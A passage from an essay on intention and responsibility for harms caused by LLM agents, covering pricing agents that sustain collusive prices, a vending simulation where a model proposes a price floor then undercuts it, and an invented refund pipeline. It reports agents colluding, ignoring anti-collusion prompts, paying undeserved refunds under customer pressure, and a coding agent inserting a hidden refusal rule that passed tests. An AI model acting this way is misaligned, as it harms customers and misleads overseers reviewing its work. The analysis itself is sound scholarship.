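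Others have had less success reproducing it. Bagaria, Wai and colleagues, in *Policing an Invisible Handshake*, gave P1 to two later OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, and extended the runs to 3,000 rounds. Prices generally fell to the competitive level. This does not quite contradict the original finding, because o3-mini needed 500 to 700 rounds to reach that level and the original runs stopped at 300. The GPT-4o result is also hard to interpret, because the model found the best price in only a third of its runs without a competitor, and Fish and colleagues had chosen GPT-4 because it passed a similar test. Still, a high price that lasts for 300 rounds may not be stable.

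Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested DeepSeek-V3.1 and again found higher prices with P1 than with P2, but did not reproduce the earlier price levels. About three-quarters of the P1 runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. The average P2 price was below the competitive price.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that two agents told to maximize profit over a long period charged 22% more than the competitive price. Agents with a short horizon charged almost exactly the competitive price. The markup also depended on the number of sellers. It was 36% with three long-horizon agents, 11% with four and 3% with five.

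But four sellers are not always enough to bring prices down. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested cheap recent models in four-seller markets, using a shortened P1. When all four sellers used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, they captured 79% of the extra profit a monopolist could make. The figure was 72% for a Gemini model from Google and 24% for one from DeepSeek. Sellers using GPT-5 nano captured none of it, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away.

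Developers can affect prices through choices that don't seem to be about pricing. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues found that agents could keep prices high when they read the full price history and set a new price every round. Agents that saw only summaries of their own profits and updated their pricing occasionally moved towards competitive prices. In *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs* (2026), Neves and Bussmann got different outcomes in English and Portuguese. A developer might choose any of these settings to save money or suit the staff, without considering competition.

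### Three developers with the same prompt

Suppose Nina, Omar and Petra each set up a pricing agent for a different online shop. Each shop's one main rival uses similar software. All three choose the same model and copy prompt P1 word for word, and in all three markets prices settle at 1.80 instead of 1.47. Unlike Maxime Boonen, who did so for B2C2, none of them typed in a price, and none of their prompts says how to treat the rival.

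Nina did not foresee this. She wanted the shop to make money and assumed that the agent would find a good price. She asked a chatbot whether the agent would lead her to collude with other sellers, and it said no. Fish and colleagues got the same answer from ChatGPT in 2024, and they point out that merchants could end up with collusive prices even if they all acted in good faith. Nina intended to make a profit and had a procedural intention that the shop charge whatever the agent chose, but she did not intend high prices. She may still have been negligent, since the research was easy to find by 2026.

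Omar had read the research and expected high prices. He did not mind them, and he used P1 because it was the first prompt he found. He would have used it just as readily if he had expected the same profit to come from low prices and large sales. He resembles Ferrero's electrician, who does not care about the light, but unlike the electrician, Omar profits from what he foresees.

Whether Omar intended high prices depends partly on what he would do if they fell. If he would look for any way to restore the profit, such as a cheaper supplier, he was aiming at profit and only expected high prices. If he would keep rewriting the prompt until prices rose again, high prices have become part of his plan and he intends them. As described so far, Omar accepted the high prices without intending them. This may not excuse him, since he knew customers would pay more and went ahead.

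Petra tried both prompts in a simulation, saw that P1 produced higher prices, and chose it for that reason. She intended high prices as clearly as Coscia intended his cancellations. Yet her prompt is identical to Nina's, so an investigator who read only the prompts could not tell the two developers apart. The investigator would need Petra's test results, or a message explaining why she had rejected P2.

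Petra may also have intended the two shops to coordinate, since her agent can't keep the market's prices high alone. When Fish and colleagues paired a P1 agent with a P2 agent, the P1 agent charged more and the P2 agent earned more. In Lee's mixed markets, the Gemini agents opened with the highest prices but earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek agents. Petra's plan works well only if the rival keeps its price up too, and if she understands this, she intends the rival to do so. People can intend things that depend on someone else's choice. A host who starts stacking the plates may intend the guests to leave, though they have agreed to nothing and are free to stay.

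A reductionist needs only Petra's intention to explain the high prices at her shop, but nobody intended the high prices at Nina's shop, unless we can extend Nina's intention to cover them.

### Does wanting the profit mean wanting the coordination?

A critic might say that Nina wanted the coordination, because someone who wants an end also wants the means to it. She asked for as much long-run profit as possible, and when two sellers compete repeatedly and can see each other's prices, keeping prices high together is one of the best ways to get it.

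That saying is plausible when a person knows that a means is necessary, but people don't intend means they are unaware of. A traveler who intends to be in Boston by noon, and knows that only the early flight will arrive in time, can hardly deny intending to take it. Nina intended her agent to charge the most profitable price, but she did not know that it would keep prices high or that long-run profit might depend on high prices. Even if the most profitable price was 1.80, she did not intend 1.80, just as Deep Blue's programmers did not intend it to take a particular pawn.

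They need not have the details in mind. If a lender sends a notorious thug to collect a debt and asks not to hear how it went, the lender has violence in mind without knowing what form it will take. A developer who suspects that an agent is matching the rival's high prices, and avoids running the test that would confirm it, is in a similar position, but Nina had no such suspicion.

Omar is harder to defend in this way, because he expected his profit to come from high prices. But expecting to profit by some means isn't enough to make that means intended. One also has to adopt it, and the means Omar adopted was the agent. He only predicted that the agent would make money through high prices. If it had made the same money in some other way, his plan would still have succeeded. This is a fine distinction, and a jury might reasonably doubt that anyone separates what they predict from what they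 intend so neatly.

The critic is also wrong to assume that the high prices always served the aim in the prompt. Prices above the monopoly level, as in Lee's GPT-5 nano markets and some of the original P1 runs, reduce the sellers' total profit. They harm customers without achieving what the developer asked for, so we can't describe them as a means to that aim.

If Nina had hired a sales manager who quietly matched the rival's prices, she would not have intended this, but the manager would have. When software replaces the manager, it is less clear that anyone intends it. The best candidate for an intention is in the agent's notes, where a plan to avoid price cuts carries over from one round to the next and, as the experiments with replaced plans showed, affects the price. Functionalists require little more than that for an intention, though Velasquez would call it as-if intentionality.

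Even if the functionalists are right, an agent can plan to keep its own price high without planning for both firms to do so. If two agents each planned only to keep their own price high, prices would stay high without either agent having a joint plan. The executives who voted to take Gulf Oil into a cartel, by contrast, all had a joint arrangement in mind.

### What the law asks for

Competition law often requires an agreement, which is different from an intention. *Position* (2026), a machine-learning conference paper, notes that tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without an explicit deal, is largely legal in the major economies. Petra may therefore have intended high prices without breaking any law.

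In *Old Crime, New Code*, a speech from May 2026, Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department rejected software as an excuse: "'The model did it' is not compliance." According to Epstein Becker Green's *Remarks Provide DOJ Viewpoint on Algorithmic Collusion and Possible Criminal Liability*, Glad thinks criminal intent depends on whether someone knowingly used a system to do what they could not lawfully do directly. This test would cover a developer who used an agent to carry out a secret deal with a rival, but it would not obviously cover Petra, who could lawfully have watched the rival's prices and kept her own high by hand.

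California changed its antitrust law from January 1, 2026. As Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* explains, a law known as AB 325 now forbids using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of a contract, trust or conspiracy to restrain trade. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Algorithmic Accountability* quotes the definition, which covers any method that two or more persons use and that relies on competitor data to influence a price. Two shops that feed each other's prices into the same language model might meet this definition, but a plaintiff relying on this ban would still have to prove that they had conspired. (The law separately forbids coercing others to adopt such an algorithm's prices.)

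The law does make it easier to start a case. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *California's Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing*, a complaint now has to be plausible but need not allege facts that tend to rule out independent action by the firms. A plaintiff might then get far enough to see the test results that distinguish Petra from Nina. Those results could show what Petra intended without showing that she had agreed to anything with the rival.

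*Position* proposes a much larger change. Regulators would presume that a firm using AI reasoning agents intends to collude, and the firm would have to show through tests that its agents compete. In the paper's experiments, agents running on DeepSeek-R1 kept prices high even when their prompts told them not to collude. Keppo and colleagues, however, found that such an instruction did affect GPT-5-mini. The presumption is false as a claim about what Nina, as a developer, had in mind, but it might still be sensible as a rule about who has to prove what. It would also burden firms in markets with many sellers, where agents often compete anyway.

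Messages between agents might supply the missing evidence of agreement. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which three newer models ran competing vending businesses and could email one another. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price, then soon sold below it. If a shop's agent emailed such a proposal and a rival's agent accepted, a court would have to decide whether the shops had agreed to anything. The firms in the Singapore case had chosen to let software make contracts for them, whereas Nina only asked her software to set a price.

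## A refund pipeline of AI agents: what its developers intend

When Nina's pricing agent kept prices high, we had to examine only one developer's intentions. A pipeline of AI agents may have dozens of developers, at companies that have little contact with each other. In an invented example, an online shop sells kitchen goods and leaves its refunds to three agents, all running on the same language model.

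The planner reads a customer's message, looks up the order and proposes what to do. The policy checker compares the proposal with the shop's written refund policy and approves or rejects it. The payer then sends either the money or a refusal. No human reads a request before the customer gets an answer. One company trained the language model, and a small software firm wrote the agents' prompts and the routing, the code that passes work from one agent to the next. Both are designers. The shop is the operator, and it is also a designer because it wrote the policy and gave the planner its aim, "reduce complaints".

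### Four customers

Alice returns an unopened kettle after ten days. The policy promises a refund for unopened goods within 30 days, and Alice gets one.

Bashir's toaster arrived cracked. This also qualifies for a refund under the policy, but the checker misreads Bashir's photograph and the payer sends a refusal. The software firm knew from its tests that the pipeline refuses about 2% of valid requests, and had told the shop.

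Carl burned a pan by leaving it on the stove. The shop owes him nothing, but he threatens to post bad reviews. The planner proposes a "goodwill refund". The software firm told the checker to reject whatever the policy forbids, and the policy does not mention goodwill. The checker therefore approves the proposal, and Carl gets the money.

Dana's mixer cost $300 and broke within a week, so the shop owes her a refund. But a developer at the software firm, who earns a bonus when the shop's refund bill falls, has hidden an instruction in the checker's prompt to treat every receipt above $200 as unreadable. Dana gets exactly the same message as Bashir.

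The shop intended refunds like Alice's. It had never heard of her, but it wrote the policy so that customers who return unopened goods in time would get their money back, and the software firm put the policy into the prompt for the same reason. Dana's refusal is just as easy to trace to someone's intention once somebody finds the hidden line. One developer, but nobody at the shop, wanted such refusals, just as the racist programmer wanted the lending program to refuse people like Mrs. Jones.

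Carl's refund is a more difficult case. It probably prevented a complaint, as the shop had asked, but the shop did not choose this means of doing so, any more than Nina chose high prices. If the owner finds the refund in the records, they might be pleased to have got rid of Carl so cheaply, or furious at having paid for a burned pan. Either reaction would fit everything the owner had wanted beforehand, which suggests that they had neither intended such refunds nor ruled them out. The software firm had not thought about goodwill. The model company may have trained its model to be obliging, but it had no view about refunds for burned pans.

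The planner wrote in its proposal that a refund would stop Carl from complaining, and this best explains the payment. A functionalist could call this an intention, as with the pricing agents' notes, but it would be the planner's intention rather than the pipeline's, because the checker only compared the proposal with a list of prohibitions and the payer only moved the money. Velasquez would say that even the planner's intention is as-if. Someone who agrees still can't trace the refund to an intention of the shop's, and would have to say that no designer or operator intended it.

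### A thousand valid requests

Suppose a thousand customers with valid claims write to the shop in a year. At an error rate of 2%, the software firm should expect about 20 wrongful refusals. If the errors are independent, the number will very probably fall between 11 and 29, and the chance of no wrongful refusals is 0.98 to the power of 1,000, which is less than two in a billion. So the firm knows with near certainty that the pipeline will wrongly refuse somebody.

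It doesn't follow that the firm intends this. Like the high prices that Omar expected, the refusals are what the legal philosopher R. A. Duff, in *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility*, calls foreseen side effects. The software firm launched the pipeline to answer requests quickly and cheaply, and wrongful refusals contribute to neither aim. If by luck all thousand customers had got their money, the firm's plan would still have fully succeeded, and nobody would have investigated why the 20 expected refusals hadn't happened. By contrast, the developer with the bonus would have opened the prompt to see what had gone wrong if Dana had got her money.

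Jeremy Bentham used "intentional" more broadly, calling consequences that someone foresees without aiming at them "obliquely intentional". On that usage, the firm obliquely intended that some customers with valid claims would go unpaid. But even then it is hard to say that the firm intended Bashir to be refused. Each valid request had only a one in fifty chance of failing, so the firm, if asked in advance, would have predicted that Bashir would get his refund.

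People can come to intend an error rate. Suppose the checker scores each claim, and the software firm lets the shop decide how high a score a claim needs to be paid. With the strict setting, the pipeline wrongly refuses 20 valid claims a year and pays 10 fraudulent ones. With the lenient setting, it refuses 5 and pays 60. If people at the shop choose the strict setting to stop fraud, they accept the 15 extra refusals as a side effect. But suppose they choose it because somebody has noticed that refused customers rarely appeal, and that the shop keeps about $60 each time one doesn't. Refusing valid claims is then how they plan to save money, so they intend some customers with valid claims to go unpaid, even though they don't know which ones. They would be disappointed if the software made fewer of these mistakes.

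As with the pricing prompt that Nina and Petra shared, the setting alone would not tell an investigator why the shop chose it.

Many real businesses probably fall between these two. The shop might know that a human reviewer would catch half the errors, but decide that a reviewer costs too much. It isn't using the refusals as a means to anything, because it would be glad if the errors disappeared at no cost. But it has decided that saving the reviewer's wages matters more than ten customers' refunds, and those customers can reasonably blame it for that.

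The errors behind the 2% figure may also fall mostly on one group of customers. Perhaps 100 of the thousand customers write in a second language, and 15 of the 20 wrongful refusals go to them. The error rate is then 15% for them and about half of one percent for everyone else. A firm that has seen only the overall figure foresees that the pipeline will refuse some valid claims, but not that most of these refusals will go to people who write imperfect English, even though both descriptions apply to the same refusals.

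### Hilbert's layers of human intent

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which a learning machine does something its makers could not foresee and nobody seems responsible. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) compares systems of many agents with what business ethicists call the problem of many hands, where a company does harm and no one person is clearly at fault. The refund pipeline looks like a possible example of both.

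Martin Hilbert, a communication researcher at the University of California, Davis, thinks there is no such gap, at least with current systems. His article *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in October 2026, starts from how machine learning works. The computer finds its own way to a goal, but somebody must first specify that goal with an objective function, a formula that scores how well the system is doing. A language model's goal is at first to predict the next word in a text. Developers then usually train it further to produce answers that people rate highly.

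Hilbert finds deliberate human choices at five layers, numbered from 0 to 4. The last column below applies them to the refund pipeline.

| Layer | What people choose | In the refund pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective function | What the system optimizes for | The model company chooses next-word prediction, then human ratings |
| 1. Training and alignment | Data, design and corrections | The model company rewards obliging answers |
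| 2. Deployment | Prompts, safeguards and audience | The software firm writes prompts and routing; the shop sets the policy and the aim |
| 3. User interaction | The particular request | Carl threatens to post bad reviews |
| 4. Duty of care | Whether to watch for harm and correct it | The shop reads the refund records, or doesn't |

He compares this to raising a child. Parents choose a language and a set of values, schools add rules, and friends and teachers make particular requests. None of them controls what the child does on a given afternoon, but we can still ask whether they were careless. A parent may not have intended a crash, but should have known whether the child needed glasses before letting them cycle to school.

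Carl is the only person in the table who specifically intended the undeserved refund, and he made the threat to get it. But he is a customer who neither designed the pipeline nor runs it. His intention explains why he wrote the message better than it explains why the pipeline paid. If he had made the same threat to a human clerk who gave in, the clerk would also have meant him to have the money.

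Hilbert uses a die to explain how responsibility varies. If a manufacturer makes a die with only one side, it knows which side will land up, so it intends that result. If it makes a fair six-sided die, it chooses the odds but not the result of any roll. Suppose that rolling the same number five times in a row would cause some damage. The manufacturer did not intend such a streak, but it sold a die that could produce one, and Hilbert suggests that a clear warning might be enough to shift the responsibility to the person rolling it. (Hilbert puts the chance at 0.01%, which is roughly right for five sixes, but the chance of five in a row of any number is about 0.08%.) On this account, a language model is a die with an astronomical number of sides. Its makers chose the process that produced the odds, but not what the model would write to Carl.

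How much responsibility each party bears depends on how specific its intention was and how foreseeable the harm was. Hilbert borrows a scale from the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law. The scale descends from purpose (wanting the result) to knowledge (being practically certain of the result), recklessness (consciously taking an unjustified risk) and negligence (overlooking a risk that one should have noticed).

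The developer who hid the rule acted with purpose. The software firm's failure to think about goodwill was negligent at worst. The refusal of Bashir's claim is harder to grade because the grade depends on how we describe it. The firm knew that the pipeline would refuse somebody with a valid claim. But there was only a small risk that it would refuse Bashir in particular, and if that risk was reasonable, the firm was not even reckless. Hilbert tells courts to ask under what description each party's conduct was intentional, but he doesn't say which description should determine the grade when two are available.

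### Lawsuits in which nobody had to intend the output

Hilbert believes American courts have been reaching this view without stating it, and relies mainly on four lawsuits. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, the judge held that a law protecting websites from liability for what other people post does not protect the websites' own design decisions, such as features that keep users scrolling. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, an appeals court held that the videos an algorithm recommends are the platform's own expression. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which concerned a chatbot linked to the suicide of a 14-year-old, the judge allowed claims that treated the chatbot as a product and declined to hold, at that stage, that its output was speech.

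The fourth is *Mobley v. Workday*, about software that screens job applicants. The 2024 ruling let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers who used its software. Hilbert overstates the ruling, saying that the court held a company liable for its software as it might be for an agent acting within its authority.

None of these rulings required proof that anyone wanted a particular output. The jury in the first case found that Meta and Google had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud", but in California malice can mean a conscious disregard for other people's safety. In June 2026, a German court similarly held Google liable for the summaries that its AI writes above search results. *AI and Liability* (Schneier 2026) quotes the court as calling them "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Presumably nobody at Google had intended,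 or even seen, the sentences at issue.

Hilbert concedes that "rarely does anyone" intend the harmful output, so he asks whose intentions did most to make it possible. The intentions he traces are to do other things, such as choose a goal, a set of training data or a prompt. Such an argument can return responsibility for Bashir's refusal to human beings, but it does not show that any human being intended the refusal.

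Some of his phrases suggest more, such as his description of AI output as "a composite of layered human intents". If this means that many deliberate human choices led to the output, it is true of all four of the shop's decisions and is a version of the causal claim that French accepted from the start. If it means that the output has a combined human intention behind it, Carl's refund seems to be a counterexample. The shop wanted fewer complaints, the software firm wanted the checker to enforce the policy, and the model company wanted obliging answers. No combination of these aims amounts to an intention to refund people who burn their own pans.

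Hilbert gives the example of an American health program that used software to select patients who needed extra care. Its designers had the software predict past healthcare costs instead of need. The Black patients it selected were sicker than the white patients it selected, so it was passing over Black patients who were as ill as some of the white patients it chose. Hilbert attributes this to the designers' choice of a stand-in, not to malice. They are answerable for choosing badly, although they did not intend the bias. "Reduce complaints" is also a stand-in, since the shop presumably wanted satisfied customers and chose a goal it could count.

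Hilbert also denies that the machine forms any intention of its own, because he thinks its goals come from people. He thinks that would change only if a system could replace its own objective function with one that owed nothing to human beings. But the dispute between Searle and Dennett about borrowed aims suggests that where an aim came from doesn't settle whose it is now. A court that accepts Hilbert's account of responsibility can leave this question open, as he recommends for questions about consciousness.

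### What Anscombe said about means

Hilbert argues that a foreseeable kind of harm is enough for liability, and cites the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe in support. In *War and Murder* (1961), an essay about killing in war, Anscombe wrote that it is nonsense to pretend you do not intend "the means you take to your chosen end". This does not support Hilbert's point, because it concerns means, not foreseeable results.

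The essay insists on the difference between the two. Anscombe imagines going to prison rather than doing something, and losing a job as a result. She says no reasonable person would call the loss of the job intentional just because she knew it must happen. Similarly, when a doctor gives a dying patient a strong painkiller, knowing that it could well kill the patient is very different from giving it in order to kill.

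Anscombe's remark about means applies to the developer who hid the rule. That developer meant to earn the bonus by refusing Dana, so they can't plead that they intended only the bonus. The remark also applies to the shop that keeps the strict setting because refused customers don't appeal, even if the owner feels sorry for those customers. Women in Parenthesis (2020) reprint a passage in which Philippa Foot, a friend and colleague of Anscombe's, says that people can regret a means and still intend it, as when we lock up someone dangerous for the safety of others. But the remark does not apply to the ordinary case of Bashir, because refusing valid claims was not a means to anything.

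A defender of Hilbert might reply that the shop couldn't have the fast, cheap checker without its errors. Anscombe accepts that a means can be hard to distinguish from something merely inseparable from it in the circumstances, but she holds that such hard cases don't prevent us from recognizing clear ones. Bashir's refusal seems to be a clear one. The prisoner couldn't go to prison without losing the job either, and Anscombe did not count the loss of the job as intended.

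Anscombe's earlier pamphlet, *Mr. Truman's Degree*, would have given Hilbert better support. When Oxford decided to give an honorary degree to Harry Truman, who had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Anscombe objected that choosing to kill the innocent as a means is always murder. She added that doing something else that you know "as a matter of statistical certainty" will kill innocent people is not necessarily murder, but that "unscrupulousness in considering the possibilities" makes it murder.

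Twenty unpaid refunds are far less serious than a massacre, but the two cases have a similar structure. The software firm is not a cheat merely because it knows that the pipeline will refuse some valid claims. But if it never asked whether it could lower the error rate cheaply, or whether the errors fell mostly on people who write in a second language, it could not excuse itself by saying that it hadn't meant to refuse anybody. This seems to be a point about guilt, not intention. It supports Hilbert's conclusion about responsibility without changing the distinction between intending and foreseeing.

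### Tools, proxies and a score for intention

Rehak (2025) takes a firmer position than Hilbert in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, arguing that AI systems are tools whose "intentions" people set from outside. On this view, real agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation and a moment of conscious decision. Even when a chatbot's answers vary unpredictably, that is because its developers deliberately built in randomness.

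But deciding to use a random process is different from deciding what it produces, as with Ben's coin toss. Rehak is right that "reduce complaints" came from outside the planner, but no designer or operator put "pay Carl" there. Rehak allows that some outputs are errors, and might classify Carl's refund as one. That would protect the claim that the planner has no aims of its own, but Rehak would have to admit that the refund matched nobody else's aims either.

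Mark Burgess, who developed a framework called Promise Theory for systems of independent parts, describes an AI agent as a proxy for the intent of its author or designer. In Promise Theory, no agent can make promises on behalf of another. From this, Burgess (2026) infers in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* that responsibility lies with whoever receives something and chooses to act on it. The language model only recommends a refund. The agent that accepts the recommendation is responsible for accepting it, and the agent's owner is ultimately responsible for the agent.

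In the shop's case, this rule would put responsibility for Carl's refund on the checker, which could have rejected the planner's proposal, and ultimately on the shop. The rule is workable, but it seems odd to hold the payer responsible for accepting the checker's decisions when the software firm gave it no way to refuse them. The rule also fits Dana's case badly, because the shop is the furthest downstream but knew nothing about the hidden line.

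Burgess is less sure about proxies when many people wrote an agent's parts. He says in a footnote that tracing its intentions back to all of them might be like calling a person a product of their culture, and that at some point it is easier to treat the agent as a new and independent individual. He compares the difficulty to assigning responsibility within a corporation, a comparison French might have welcomed. But it may be easier to treat something as an individual only because we have lost track of who wrote it, and losing track of them doesn't give it intentions it lacked before. If the software firm kept records of who wrote each prompt, the pipeline would work the same way.

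Allessia Chiappetta and Robert Mahari, of Stanford's center for legal informatics, set aside the question of whose intention it is and propose to measure how far a system behaves as though it had any. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, would score a system from 0 to 4 on each of five things:

- purpose, or whether it sticks to a stable objective;
- foresight, or whether it anticipates consequences;
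- volition, or whether it starts things without a prompt;
- temporal commitment, or whether it keeps to a plan over time and after interruptions;
- coherence, or whether its steps and explanations fit together.

The average determines one of five levels, and a higher level calls for closer human supervision. Suppose the shop's planner scores 3 for purpose, 2 for foresight, 3 for volition, 1 for temporal commitment and 3 for coherence. The average is 2.4, which puts the planner at level 2. If the software firm then gives the planner a memory, so that it can pursue a plan for an unhappy customer over several weeks, its score for temporal commitment might rise to 4. That would raise the average to 3.0 and move the planner to level 3.

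These numbers are made up, and Chiappetta and Mahari say nobody has yet validated the test. The idea is still useful, because the software firm would add the memory on purpose. Designers can intend a system to pursue aims persistently without having any intention about what it will do to achieve them. Chiappetta and Mahari conclude that when such a system does harm, its developers may lack the state of mind the law requires, its users may be too far from the decision, and the system itself can't bear legal duties.

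The score doesn't show who intended any one of the four decisions, though, because the same planner, with the same score, handled both Alice's kettle and Carl's pan. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes an "intention quotient" for particular events, which investigators could use after an accident to analyze whether an automated system had behaved as if it meant the result to happen. A high quotient for Carl's refund would be evidence about the planner, but it wouldn't establish what the shop or the software firm had wanted.

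### How developers describe their part

The people who build such systems do not always see the systems' output as their own. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 developers at IBM who had each worked on an AI agent product for users and dealt with its risks. They came from different product teams, and seven worked on customer support. Fifteen of the 35 described limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or that they regarded as outside their job.

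One developer, whose agent handled inquiries about credit cards, said, "I'm the tech guy." This developer accepted the task of making the agent's behavior reproducible, but considered it "basically the organization's responsibility" when it wasn't. Another had worked on a system that combined agents from several teams, which made it hard to say who was responsible when something failed. The developers also disagreed about users. One thought an office worker whose agent performs badly is to blame, as with any other tool, while another did not want anyone to lose their job over an agent's mistake.

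The study covers one company, and Lee and colleagues asked about risks, not intentions. But the answers suggest that foresight can be divided among developers in the same way as work. Seven of the 35 worried about errors that build up as agents pass work along. Suppose three teams each build one of the shop's agents, each agent makes a mistake on 2% of requests, and any one mistake spoils the result. If the mistakes are independent, the pipeline handles 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 94%, of requests correctly. About 59 in a thousand requests would fail. Each team could have foreseen the 20 mistakes its own agent would make, but perhaps nobody calculated the failure rate of the whole pipeline.

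The developer's remark about being the tech guy resembles an example in Anscombe's book *Intention*. A man pumps water into a house, knowing that it is poisoned, and says he didn't care and was only doing his job. Anscombe asks whether we can determine people's intentions just from what they say about them. If the man really is indifferent, poisoning the household may not be part of what he intends, but he still knowingly pumps poison into a house. Similarly, the software firm's developers may sincerely say that they only write prompts. That could be a true account of their intentions but still a poor defense if they know that the prompts will cheat people like Dana.

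Developers who use AI agents to write code describe themselves rather differently. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, studied 2025 writing by four prominent programmers and one recorded coding session, then surveyed a larger group in 2026. All four programmers decided the software's purpose, constraints and success criteria before giving an agent any work, and they kept accountability for themselves. By 2026 agents were doing much more, but Ververs and colleagues found that the agents' role was still fundamentally supportive and that humans were still accountable.

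The two groups may differ because a programmer who asks an agent for code can read it before using it, whereas the developers at IBM often depended on components that other teams controlled. Contracts also encourage programmers to take responsibility. According to *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026), the terms of service for AI coding assistants make the developers who use them accountable for checking their output. These terms apply whether or not a developer intended the result.

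This could matter to Dana. Suppose no one at the software firm was trying to earn a bonus, and the developer had asked a coding agent to make the checker better at spotting forged receipts. The agent changed several hundred lines and, among them, added the instruction to treat every receipt above $200 as unreadable. The developer skimmed the changes, saw that the tests passed and approved them. Dana would get the same refusal because of the same line in the same prompt. The developer would be accountable for that line under the contract, and would probably feel accountable too, but would have intended only to accept what the agent wrote.
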